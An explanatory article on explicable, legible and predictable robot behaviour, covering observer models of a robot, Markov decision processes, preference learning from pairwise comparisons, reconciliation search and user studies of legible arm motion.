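# Explicable and legible robot behaviour: planning, learning from human feedback, and the effect of mistaken beliefs

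## What makes a robot's behaviour explicable, legible or predictable?

Explicable and legible behaviour are two aims of research in robotics and automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions in advance. A robot's behaviour is explicable when it is close to what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. It is legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early. Predictability is how easily the observer can anticipate the remaining steps. Much of this research addresses the problem that the best plan for the robot can look like a malfunction to someone who misunderstands the robot or its surroundings.

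*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a drone that has to fly to a destination. On a calm day it flies almost straight, as an observer expects. If a strong wind blows up without the observer knowing, that flight may become impossible, which leaves two routes. A wide curve is the most efficient because it needs fewer sharp turns. A zigzag is less efficient but looks more like the straight flight, so Gong and Zhang judge that the observer would probably find it the more expected of the two, though they did not show the routes to anyone. The zigzag is neither the drone's most efficient flight nor the one the observer expected, so a method that could only choose between those two would never find it.

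The drone and the person watching it use different models of the drone. The drone plans with the robot's model, $M_R$, which includes the wind. The person's model of the robot, $M_H$, leaves the wind out, so the person expects a straight flight. This is a difference in dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. The two models can also differ in reward, since a passenger may care more about a smooth ride than the designer did, or in action costs, if the observer assigns no cost to the drone's sharp turns. In *Explicability?*, a survey of the field, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) add beliefs about the current state, the robot's goals and its capabilities to these differences. They also point out that a person with an accurate model may still lack the computing power to work out the robot's plan from it.

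A robot that aims to meet a person's expectations can't simply plan with $M_H$. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) explains that the person's model may contain plans that the robot cannot carry out, or that would take prohibitive resources. The robot can use $M_H$ to guide its search, but it has to use $M_R$ to check which plans are feasible.

### Plans, policies and expected return

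In the simplest setting, every action has one certain outcome. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, as well as effects and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A plan is valid if it leads from the initial state to the goal, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. All of these properties depend on the model. The straight flight is valid and optimal in $M_H$ but may not be valid in $M_R$.

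In wind, however, the same command can take the drone to different places. A fixed sequence of actions then works poorly, because nobody knows in advance which state each later action will start from. The robot instead needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state it might reach.

The usual mathematical setting for policies is the Markov decision process. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, give the standard ingredients: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ with the probability that an action in one state leads to another, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action,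 whatever happened earlier. Gong and Zhang add a distribution $\rho$ over starting states and let the two models share everything except dynamics and reward:

$$M_R = (S, A, T_R, r_R, \rho, \gamma), \qquad M_H = (S, A, T_H, r_H, \rho, \gamma)$$

The designer writes $r_R$, the engineered reward. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the average, over everything that chance might do, of the discounted rewards it collects:

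$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \big]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first move of a run that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$, $r_1$ is the reward for the second, and so on. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

An invented example shows that a wrong belief about dynamics is enough to change the best policy. Suppose the drone earns 100 on the move that reaches the destination and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In $M_H$, the straight heading always arrives on the third move, so it is worth $0.9^2 \times 100 = 81$. The curve arrives on the fifth move and is worth $0.9^4 \times 100 \approx 65.6$. In $M_R$, the wind carries a drone on the straight heading away for good nine times in ten, so that heading is worth only $0.1 \times 81 = 8.1$, while the curve is still worth 65.6. The robot and the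 observer therefore rank the two policies in opposite order, even though they use the same reward.

### What the observer knows and what remains to infer

Chakraborti and colleagues wrote their survey because researchers were using "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. The survey's definitions distinguish these properties by the observer's position.

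| Property | The observer knows | What the behaviour should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicable | the goal | stay close to a plan the observer expects |
| Predictable | the goal and the steps so far | leave few ways for the plan to continue |
| Legible | a set of possible goals | single out the real goal early |

Explicability, legibility and predictability are matters of degree, and they can conflict within a single scene. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes an office robot on a grid that can move left, right or down, but never up or into a cell it has already visited. The robot is fetching coffee, but a floor manager thinks it could be fetching either coffee or the mail. One opening is explicable because it makes sense for both errands, but it does not show which one the robot is on. Another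 takes a long detour past the last point from which the robot could still reach the mail. This opening is highly legible by the older definition, because coffee is the only errand still possible. A third looks odd and does not reveal the errand clearly, but it is predictable, because after its five steps the manager can easily guess the rest of the route.

A robot can become more predictable by starting with an odd action. In an example from *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a robot must visit five targets, and the observer knows this. The shortest tour starts with target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, the observer can guess with high probability that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow. The paper defines the $t$-predictability of a plan as the probability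 that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first $t$ actions correctly infers all the others. It distinguishes this from legibility with the example of a kitchen robot that picks up a knife. The robot's behaviour is legible if the cook can infer that it is going to slice vegetables, whereas predictability depends on whether the cook can infer the order in which it will slice them.

A predictable plan can be inexplicable if an odd first move makes the rest of the plan obvious. When several routes fully match the observer's expectations and nothing shows which one the robot will take, its plan is explicable but unpredictable. Before the robot moves, however, a predictable plan must also be explicable, because the observer can base predictions only on expectations.

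The detour in the office works only if the manager is certain that the robot is after either coffee or mail. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this online. They told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and they put a plant and a bin on the map. Of 30 people who saw an inexplicable path of this kind, 27 answered that the robot was after neither coffee nor mail. Of 31 who saw an explicable path to the coffee, 28 named the coffee. The samples are small and the researchers placed the plant and bin to provoke doubt, but the difference between the groups is very large, and real offices contain such objects too.

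One explanation gives the observer an extra hypothesis, roughly "I don't understand this robot", under which every behaviour is about equally likely. Explicability is the total probability the observer gives to all the other hypotheses, and legibility is the probability given to just those with the right goal. Legibility can never exceed explicability, so behaviour that baffles the observer cannot be legible.

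A second experiment in the same work suggests that explicability depends on more than distance from an expected plan. Twenty-two participants rated the same kind of detour on two nearly identical maps, one of which had more alternative routes closer to the straight line they expected. On a scale where 10 meant completely surprising, the detour averaged 8.2 on that map and 7.6 on the other ($p = 0.04$). A detour seems to be slightly more surprising when the robot could have taken more routes closer to the expected one. This is weak evidence because the sample and the difference were both small, but it fits the theory.

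### The same words in other papers

"Predictable" has more than one sense in this literature. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) treats legibility and predictability in robot arm motion as inferences in opposite directions and finds that they can contradict each other. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares them to handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly for others, but in a diary they use their usual handwriting, which is what a friend would expect to find there. Predictable motion is likewise motion that matches what an observer expects, given the goal. Planning researchers call this explicable. The quantity that Fisac and colleagues define reduces to this older sense of predictability when $t = 0$ and the observer has seen nothing yet.

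The groups' different assumptions about people's expectations help explain the clash. For a reaching arm, researchers can reasonably assume that people expect a short, direct path, so the lowest-cost motion is also the expected one and researchers don't need to find out what $M_H$ contains. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) still relies on that assumption to equate low-cost plans with predictable ones. People's expectations of a robot that delivers mail and empties bins vary much more, so researchers have to model or learn them.

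Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, define explicability and predictability differently again, by whether people can attach task labels to the robot's actions. Chakraborti and colleagues object that someone may be able to say what each action is for without having expected the plan. Lepers and colleagues define predictability step by step, as the observer's probability of guessing the next action or the next state, because guessing a whole trajectory makes little sense when random events can change it. The meaning of "legible" has varied least. Some planning researchers say "transparent" instead, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), which plans motion for several observers at once, still uses the formulation from Dragan's group.

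### Learning from comparisons

A person's model of the robot is hidden, and Gong and Zhang consider it impractical to ask people directly what they believe about a robot's dynamics and how they would reward it. People can, however, watch two short clips and choose one. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error to raise its expected return, and it normally needs a designer to write the reward function. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead fits the reward function to people's choices between pairs of behaviours, then uses it to train a policy.

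The link between a reward function and a choice is a formula that goes back to a 1952 model by Bradley and Terry. Add up the fitted reward over each clip to get $R_1$ and $R_2$. The probability that the person chooses clip 1 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(R_1)}{\exp(R_1) + \exp(R_2)}$$

Researchers call this a softmax choice model. If the clips score 2 and 1, the probability of choosing the first is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The formula allows for inconsistent choices, and for more of them when the scores are close.

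Fitting uses the formula to infer the reward function from people's recorded choices. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward function gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. The program adjusts the reward function to reduce the total penalty. If people choose clip 1 nine times out of ten, the best-fitting difference between the scores is $\ln 9$, about 2.2.

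The method is still standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as a useful approximation that often works well, and *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) sets out the same formula and penalty. *RENEW* (2026) applies the method to a learned model of dynamics instead of a reward, using people's comparisons to correct that model. What the scores measure depends on what people were thinking of when they chose, not on the mathematics.

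Gong and Zhang ask people which behaviour is more expected, rather than which they prefer, but keep the formula used for preferences. The surrogate reward they fit, $u_H$, therefore scores how expected each action is in each state, not how much the person wants it. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that doesn't vacuum at night. One resident may not want vacuuming during sleep, while another may not expect anyone to design a robot that vacuums at such hours. The robot's behaviour is the same in both cases, and Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the distinction may make no difference to the planning algorithm, which has to weigh two models either way.

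Which question people answer can make a large difference to a program that learns from their answers. Suppose ten people compare the drone's zigzag with its curve. Eight choose the zigzag when asked which is more expected, which puts it ahead by $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ in log-odds. Seven choose the curve when asked which they prefer, because it looks smoother, and this puts the curve ahead by about 0.85. If the program pools equal numbers of answers to the two questions, the zigzag wins 11 of 20 comparisons and leads by 0.2. This result is close to indifference and describes neither what these people expect nor what they like.

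People who are asked what they expect a robot to do can still answer with what they would like it to do, and careful wording of the question may not prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues, several of whom had helped run two early experiments on explicable planning, call the design of both "noticeably susceptible" to this confusion.

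## How does a planner find a plan that people expect?

The first methods for explicable task planning use the simplest setting, in which every action has exactly one possible outcome and a plan is a list of actions. The planner represents the world as a set of facts, such as "the cup is on the tray", and describes each action's preconditions and effects in terms of these facts. An ordinary planner searches for an optimal plan in $M_R$ and does not use $M_H$.

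A planner that also has $M_H$ can work out which plan the person expects, but the robot can't always carry that plan out. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot waiter that serves two booths from a kitchen. Customers expect it to drive between two tables. They don't know that it can't pass there and has to go around, so no plan in $M_R$ matches the one they expect. In other cases the robot could follow the expected plan, but doing so would be very inefficient. *Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot crossing a grid in which some cells have glass floors. Reflections from the glass force it to use special sensors, which makes those cells inefficient to cross. An observer who doesn't know this expects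 it to drive straight across.

The planner therefore has to find a plan that works in $M_R$ at a reasonable cost and comes close to what $M_H$ leads the person to expect:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi_R} \Big[\, c_R(\pi) + \lambda \min_{\pi_H \in \Pi_H} d(\pi, \pi_H) \Big]$$

Here $\Pi_R$ is the set of plans that reach the goal in $M_R$, and $c_R(\pi)$ is the robot's cost for plan $\pi$. $\Pi_H$ is the set of plans the person expects, which researchers usually take to be the lowest-cost plans in $M_H$. The distance $d$ measures how different two plans are, and the inner minimum selects the expected plan nearest to the robot's. The reconciliation factor $\lambda$ sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to bring its plan closer to an expected one. Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, add cost and distance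 directly, which is the same as setting $\lambda = 1$.

With $\lambda = 0$, the formula describes an ordinary cost-optimal planner, which may choose a plan that people don't expect. Zhang and colleagues give an example in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. A robot that has to darken a bright room can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or stand in front of the window. Standing in front of the window may use the least battery power, but people expect the robot to do one of the other two.

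To use the formula, researchers need to know what people expect and how they judge departures from it. Zhang and colleagues learn one function that replaces both. Kulkarni and colleagues write $M_H$ as a planning model and learn only how people judge a plan's distance from what they expect.

### Learning how people label actions

Zhang and colleagues learn which task people would attach to each action, such as "picking up the cup" when a robot arm reaches, grips and lifts. An action counts as inexplicable if people can't attach any task to it. This approach avoids modelling the person's hidden beliefs, which may take a quite different form from the robot's model.

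In one example, a rover on a small grid has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. The available labels for its actions are "collect", "store" and "observe". The rover drives to a resource and loads it, and an observer would label both actions "collect". The observer now expects it to head for the storage area, but it drives off in another direction. The observer can still explain this surprising move as the start of "observe". Then the rover drives straight back for no apparent reason, and this action gets no label. The explicability score is the share of actions with at least one label, so these four actions score 0.75.

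The surprising third action counts in full because the observer found a purpose for it afterwards. Chakraborti and colleagues criticise this weakness. A separate predictability score partly compensates for it. For each action, the observer also predicts the next task, and the score is the share of steps at which the prediction is correct.

A conditional random field learns to reproduce people's labels. This statistical model labels all the steps of a sequence together, so the label of one step can depend on its neighbours. Its input for each step is the action and the facts that hold after it. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks or transformers could be used instead.

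The simplest way to use the learned labels is to generate several plans within a cost limit and choose the one with the highest predicted score. Zhang and colleagues also built the predictions into FastForward, an existing planner. For each possible next state, FastForward estimates the remaining steps by solving a simplified version of the problem. The label model scores the steps so far together with the estimated ones, and the planner combines that score with an estimate of the remaining cost to choose the next state. The estimated steps may not form a valid plan, so the score is only a rough guide until the plan is complete.

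When a plan is scored by the share of its actions that people label, Zhang and colleagues think a planner is unlikely to improve the score by adding many ordinary actions to dilute an odd one, because people label an action in context and would give no label to a pointless repetition.

### Simulated rovers and real blocks

The first tests used simulated rovers on a 4 × 4 grid, without human participants. To make the rovers behave oddly, the researchers gave them hidden goals, extra places to visit that an observer would not know about. A rule labelled only the actions that brought the known goal closer. After training on 1,000 samples with up to three hidden goals, the model predicted scores for 100 new samples with up to six. Most predictions fell between 50% and 150% of the correct score. This wide margin did not grow noticeably as the number of hidden goals increased.

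Even rough predictions improved the plans. When the program chose among 20 candidate plans, its choices were more explicable than random ones, and the gap widened as the number of hidden goals grew. The modified FastForward planner also produced significantly more explicable plans than the original in every trial. This comparison included only problems where the original planner's plan had a predicted score below 0.85, so it measures the improvement only where the original plan could be made noticeably more explicable.

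Zhang and colleagues report that plans were only about 10% longer with a version of the planner that aimed for predictability. The increase in their averages is slightly smaller, at 6.5%. Across six trials, the original planner's plans averaged 23.1 steps and the modified planner's averaged 24.6. The increase in individual trials ranged from almost zero to 12%.

The test with people used a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and others light, but they looked identical to the participants. Heavy blocks took the robot more effort to lift. If a heavy block was already on the table, the plan requiring the least effort could be to leave it there and stack two light ones on top, even if this took more actions. The extra actions looked wasteful to an observer who thought all the blocks were alike.

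The researchers wrote and labelled plans for 23 towers of three blocks. They then swapped the names of the blocks in every possible way, which turned the 23 plans into about 15,000 training samples. For the test, they chose eight new problems with towers of three to five blocks where an inexplicable plan was likely. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched videos of a cost-optimal plan and an explicable plan for each problem, labelled the actions, and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10.

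Participants labelled 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the cost-optimal plans. The average ratings were 9.65 and 6.92, respectively. Both the explicability scores and the ratings differed significantly ($p < 0.001$).

The difference is large, and the ratings give some independent support to the label-based score. The difference would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems, because the researchers picked problems where a cost-optimal planner was likely to do badly. The only label available was "building tower", so participants were in effect judging whether each action helped to build the tower.

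### Measuring the distance between two plans

Kulkarni and colleagues use a planning model for $M_H$ in the same format as $M_R$, but its actions can have different preconditions, effects and costs. An ordinary planner can then compute the expected plans. To compare them with the robot's plan, the researchers use three existing measures, each running from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

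Action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans. If $A(\pi)$ is the set of actions in plan $\pi$, then

$$d_A(\pi, \pi_H) = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi_H)|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi_H)|}$$

Suppose one plan consists of the actions $a, b, c, d$ and the other of $a, b, e$. The plans share two of the five different actions, so the distance is $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$. The order of the actions does not affect the distance.

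Causal-link distance applies the same formula to links between consecutive actions. A link exists when one action produces a fact that the next action needs. For example, picking up a cup makes it possible to put the cup on a tray.

State-sequence distance goes through the two plans in step and compares the facts that hold at each point. If the longer plan has $n$ states and the shorter one $n'$, then

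$$d_S(\pi, \pi_H) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n'} \Delta(s_k, s_k^H) + n - n'\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the share of facts on which two states disagree, calculated in the same way as action distance. Each extra state in the longer plan counts as a complete mismatch.

In the glass-floor example, the measures give different distances for the same pair of plans. The observer expects the robot to take four moves straight through the middle of the grid, but its optimal route takes six moves around the middle. The routes share three of seven different moves, so the action distance is 4/7, or 0.57. They share only one of seven causal links, so the causal-link distance is 6/7, or 0.86. The state-sequence distance is 4/5, or 0.8, because the routes match at one of the five positions compared before the goal.

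Once a distance measure is chosen, we can calculate the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose an ordinary move costs 1, the move onto the glass costs 5, and these two routes are the only candidates. The detour then costs 6 and the expected route costs 8. With action distance, the detour's total becomes $6 + 0.57\lambda$, while the expected route's total stays at 8. The robot should take the detour if $\lambda$ is below 3.5 and cross the glass if it is above.

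Action distance alone would miss some obvious mistakes. Suppose a driver expects a car to turn on its left signal and then take three steps to move into the left lane. If the car moves first and signals afterwards, its plan contains the same actions, so the action distance is 0. But if a state records only the car's position and whether the signal is on, the state-sequence distance is 0.75, because the two plans' states differ completely after each of the first three steps and match after the fourth.

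Nobody knows in advance how much weight people give to each kind of difference, so Kulkarni and colleagues learn it from ratings. People mark every action in a set of sample plans as explicable (1) or inexplicable (0), and a plan's score is the average of its marks. For each sample plan, a program finds the nearest expected plan and calculates the three distances to it. A regression then fits a function that predicts a plan's score from its distances.

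Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the nearest expected plan is a proxy for the plan the person had in mind, which may be a different one. They also mention a simpler measure, the difference in cost between the two plans, but it requires knowing the cost the person assigns to every action and assumes that people judge a plan by its cost alone.

### Why the search continues after the first plan

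Kulkarni and colleagues use the learned function to guide an algorithm called reconciliation search. They built it into Fast Downward, another existing planner. The algorithm keeps a list of partial plans. It repeatedly takes the one with the highest predicted explicability, extends it by each possible next action, and drops any extension that exceeds a fixed cost limit. To predict the score of a partial plan, it compares the plan with one that leads to the same state in $M_H$. Whenever a plan reaches the goal, the algorithm stores it and keeps searching.

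The search has to continue because one more action can raise or lower a plan's score. In the researchers' example of a late turn signal, people accept the three moves to the left but not the signal that follows them, so the four actions are marked 1, 1, 1 and 0. The plan's score stays at 1 for three steps and drops to 0.75 at the end. A plan that signals first keeps a score of 1 throughout, but the two plans have the same score until the last step, so the search may complete the worse one first.

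A better plan can score lower at the start. If its first action is one that people don't expect and the next nine are ones they do, its score starts at 0 and ends at 0.9. A search that stopped at its first solution could return the 0.75 plan without ever extending this one.

Reconciliation search therefore continues until it has found every loop-free plan within the cost limit, then returns the one with the highest predicted score. A user can stop this "anytime" algorithm early and take the best plan found so far. A full search is practical only for fairly small problems, because the number of possible plans can grow very quickly with their length.

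The algorithm also differs from the formula it is meant to solve because it treats cost as a limit instead of a term in a sum. It therefore prefers a plan just within the limit to one with a much lower cost if the first plan's predicted score is even slightly higher. The choice of limit replaces $\lambda$ in controlling the trade-off between cost and score.

### Tests with a car and a delivery robot

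Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated autonomous car that shares the road with human drivers. Twenty people with driving licences watched simulations of 40 plans for 16 problems and marked each action as explicable or not. Nineteen judged eight plans each and one judged seven, which gave 159 training samples.

The same people answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built $M_H$ from the majority answers. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, and 16 wanted it to keep to the centre of its lane at other times. The researchers left out two questions on which opinion was divided. In the published tally, 15 people said the car should wait at a four-way stop until the intersection is clear, but the text describes a model based on the opposite answer, so one of the two must be wrong. If the tally is right, $M_H$ conflicted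 with most participants' answer to that question.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did best of the four regression methods. Its $R^2$ was 0.90, so it accounted for 90% of the variation in the plans' scores. Ridge regression, a linear method, reached only 0.54, which suggests that people don't simply add up the three distances. The researchers don't report a separate figure for plans outside the training data, where a random forest usually does less well.

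Ten people then judged a cost-optimal plan and an explicable plan for each of 13 problems. The explicable plan had the higher average score for every problem. The researchers published the averages as a chart without a significance test, but this result would be very unlikely if the two kinds of plan were equally explicable. In seven problems the explicable plan had a higher cost than the optimal one. In the other six the costs were equal, so the car could meet expectations with an optimal plan. A cost-optimal planner might have found those six plans by chance, but it does not favour them over odd-looking plans with the same cost.

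The second test used a Fetch robot, a mobile robot with one arm, which delivered parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. Carrying a drink and a device together saves a trip, but the cup may tip and spill onto the device. This time a domain expert supplied $M_H$ and gave risky actions like this a higher cost. Two people labelled each sample plan, which produced 40 training samples, and the random forest reached an $R^2$ of 0.75.

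Nine people judged plans for eight new problems from pictures of the intermediate steps. They again gave higher scores to the explicable plans, all of which were less efficient because the robot made separate trips. They gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on devices.

These results show that people approve of separate trips, but are weaker evidence that people expect them. People may have marked the combined trip as inexplicable because they didn't want coffee on a laptop. The car questionnaire has a similar problem, because people were answering what the car "should" do. The delivery result also has a simpler explanation. The risk of a spill was real, and a cost-optimal planner would have made separate trips too if the robot's own model, $M_R$, had included the expected cost of the damage. So the "mistaken" person was arguably right, and $M_R$ needed correcting.

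### What researchers must supply

The two methods need different information before planning starts.

| | Learned labels | Learned distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's model and goal | required | required |
| Person's model | not required | a complete planning model, with action costs |
| Input from people | task labels for the actions in sample plans | a mark of 1 or 0 for each action in sample plans |
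| Other preparation | a list of possible task labels | a table matching actions that have different names in the two models |
| What the program learns | which labels people would give a new plan | how the three distances combine into a score |

The label method suits cases where nobody can describe what people believe about the robot. It provides less information, since an unlabelled action shows that people were puzzled but not which of their beliefs caused this. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that a complete $M_H$ is realistic in homes and factories, where norms determine how people expect a task to be done. Sreedharan and colleagues add search and rescue, where the person and the robot may start with the same model, but the robot's model changes as its sensors pick up more.

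Both methods assume that the person knows the goal and that their expectations stay the same while the plan runs, although watching the robot may well change them. Neither method sets a separate limit on danger, so a plan's safety depends entirely on the costs and preconditions in $M_R$. The user studies compare each method with cost-optimal planning but not with the other, so they don't show whether the extra work of building $M_H$ produces better plans.

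In the restaurant, neither method can produce the route that customers expect, because the robot can't drive it. Kulkarni and colleagues propose changing the room. With two barriers in place, customers would expect the robot to go around the tables, which is already its lowest-cost route. To choose changes, a designer weighs the inexplicability that remains, the cost of the changes and the cost of the robot's plans. The cost of the plans has to be included because some changes would prevent surprising behaviour only by stopping the robot from serving meals.

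Barriers are a one-time expense, whereas a robot that meets expectations by taking a less efficient route loses efficiency on every trip. If the robot keeps its odd route, regular customers get used to it, and Kulkarni and colleagues model this by discounting later surprises. Suppose the first odd trip counts as 1 unit of surprise and each later trip as 0.9 times the one before. The total can never exceed 10 units, however long the robot works there. If surprise is the only concern, barriers that cost the equivalent of more than 10 units of surprise are not worth building.

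## How can a robot's movement show its goal early?

Planners for explicable behaviour assume that the observer knows the robot's goal, but often the observer doesn't. Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table and two objects remain. The person has to work out which one the robot is reaching for so they can take the other. If the objects stand close together, the straight reach that people expect looks nearly the same for both until late in the movement. The robot can show its goal sooner by curving its arm away from the object it will leave.

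Dragan and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in 2013. The formula uses a model of how an observer guesses the goal of an unfinished movement, and scores a path by how early and how strongly the observer would favour the right goal.

### Inferring the goal from part of a path

The model still assumes that people expect an arm to take the lowest-cost path. Let $c_H(\xi)$ be the cost of a path $\xi$ according to $M_H$. A path with a slightly higher cost would not be very surprising, so the model gives every path a probability proportional to $\exp(-c_H(\xi))$. Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7.

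Now suppose the observer has seen the robot move from its start $s_0$ to a position $q$ along the partial path $\xi_t$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal $G$ is proportional to its prior $P(G)$, which is how likely the observer thought it before the robot moved, times the probability that a robot heading for $G$ would begin with $\xi_t$. To find the second factor, take all the paths from $s_0$ to $G$, weighted by their probabilities, and work out what share of them begin with $\xi_t$. There are infinitely many such paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by its cheapest path. This gives

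$$P(G \mid \xi_t) \propto P(G)\, \exp\Big(-\big[c_H(\xi_t) + c_H^{*}(q, G)\big] + c_H^{*}(s_0, G)\Big)$$

where $c_H^{*}(q, G)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $q$ to $G$. The bracket holds the cost so far plus the best remaining cost, and the last term is the best cost from the start. The exponent is therefore minus the cost that the robot would have wasted if it were heading for $G$. Without the last term, a distant goal would look unlikely just because every path to it is expensive.

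Take an invented example with a left and a right goal that both cost 10 from the start and are equally likely beforehand. The robot is going left. A direct first step costs 2 and leaves 8 to the left goal and 9 to the right. The wasted cost is $2 + 8 - 10 = 0$ for the left goal and $2 + 9 - 10 = 1$ for the right, so

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

An exaggerated step also costs 2, but it swings further left, leaving a remaining cost of 8.4 to the left goal and 10.5 to the right. The wasted costs are now 0.4 and 2.5, and $P(\text{left})$ rises to about 0.89. The swing increases the wasted cost for both goals, but much more for the right one. It also helps against a misleading prior. If the observer had initially thought the right goal three times as likely, $P(\text{left})$ would be 0.48 after the direct step and 0.73 after the exaggerated one.

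The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal $G^{*}$ over the whole movement, which lasts for a time $T$:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^{*} \mid \xi_t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

The weight $f(t)$ shrinks over time because a correct guess is more useful while the person can still act on it. Suppose we check three moments and weight them 3, 2 and 1. With probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98, the direct path scores 0.82. With probabilities of 0.89, 0.95 and 0.99, the exaggerated path scores 0.93. A plain average would give 0.86 and 0.94, a smaller difference, because the probabilities differ most at the start.

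### Why exaggeration needs a limit

To generate a legible path, Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts with the predictable one, stored as a list of positions, and repeatedly shifts the positions in the direction that raises the score fastest. The resulting paths bend away from the other goal, much as animators exaggerate a character's movements, although the program wasn't explicitly programmed to exaggerate. The bend is wider when the goals are closer together. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because bending to either side would suggest the goal on that side. If an obstacle is on the outer side of the path, the program steers the robot closer to it than people expect.

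However, the program can keep widening the bend forever. One reason is that the cost so far is the same for every goal and cancels out. If the robot in the example had made a pointless loop with a cost of 20 before reaching the same position, $P(\text{left})$ would still be 0.73, although a real observer would wonder about the loop.

The other reason is the cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa use the sum of squared speeds, which makes the remaining cost proportional to the squared distance from the goal. The log-odds of the true goal then depend on the difference between the squared distances to the two goals. That difference grows by the same amount for every centimetre the robot moves sideways, away from the other goal, so a wider path always scores higher. If the cost were the length of the path, the benefit would level off, because the distances to the two goals can't differ by more than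 the distance between the goals.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, solve this by limiting the cost that the observer assigns to the path, $c_H(\xi) \le \beta$. In the example, the direct path costs 10 in total and the exaggerated one 10.4. A wider step that leaves a remaining cost of 9.5 to the left goal and 12 to the other would raise $P(\text{left})$ to 0.92, but the total cost would be 11.5, so a limit of 11 rules it out. Once a path reaches the limit, the program in effect maximises legibility minus a multiple of the cost. This resembles the weighted sum used in explicable planning, except that the limit determines the weight.

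The formula doesn't determine the right value for the limit $\beta$, so Dragan and Srinivasa ran an experiment to find it. They showed people slow videos of a dot heading for one of two goals and asked them to stop the video as soon as they were confident which goal it was. Each person saw one of seven paths, from the predictable one up to one with a limit of 320. Earlier correct answers scored higher, and wrong answers scored 0. Of the 320 people recruited, 297 gave usable answers. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path, and the average score peaked at a limit of 40.

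Dragan and Srinivasa expected the score to fall again with wider limits, but it didn't fall significantly. Most people who saw the widest path stopped the video either almost at once or near the end, so the score was a poor measure of how they interpreted the middle. The researchers therefore showed 90 other people only the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal. People were more often right, and more confident, with a limit of 40 than with the predictable path or a limit of 320. The published $p$-value for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320 is 0.45, but this must be a misprint, since the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.02 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

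The same people also rated how strongly they believed the dot was going to neither goal. This belief was much stronger at 320 than at 40 ($p < 0.001$). The office robot's detour provoked the same reaction. The formula can't predict this reaction, because the probabilities it assigns to the listed goals always add up to 1.

### People's expectations of a real arm

Before they generated legible paths automatically, Dragan and colleagues tested whether a path with a better legibility score was easier to read and less expected. They filmed a dot, a human arm and HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. For each character, they made one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility. They kept HERB's timing, elbow and fingers the same in both films, and cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't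 follow the person's gaze.

They recruited 432 people online and split them between two experiments. In the first, people knew the goal, drew the path they expected, watched both films of one character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each film matched their expectation. In the second, people watched one film and stopped it when they knew the goal.

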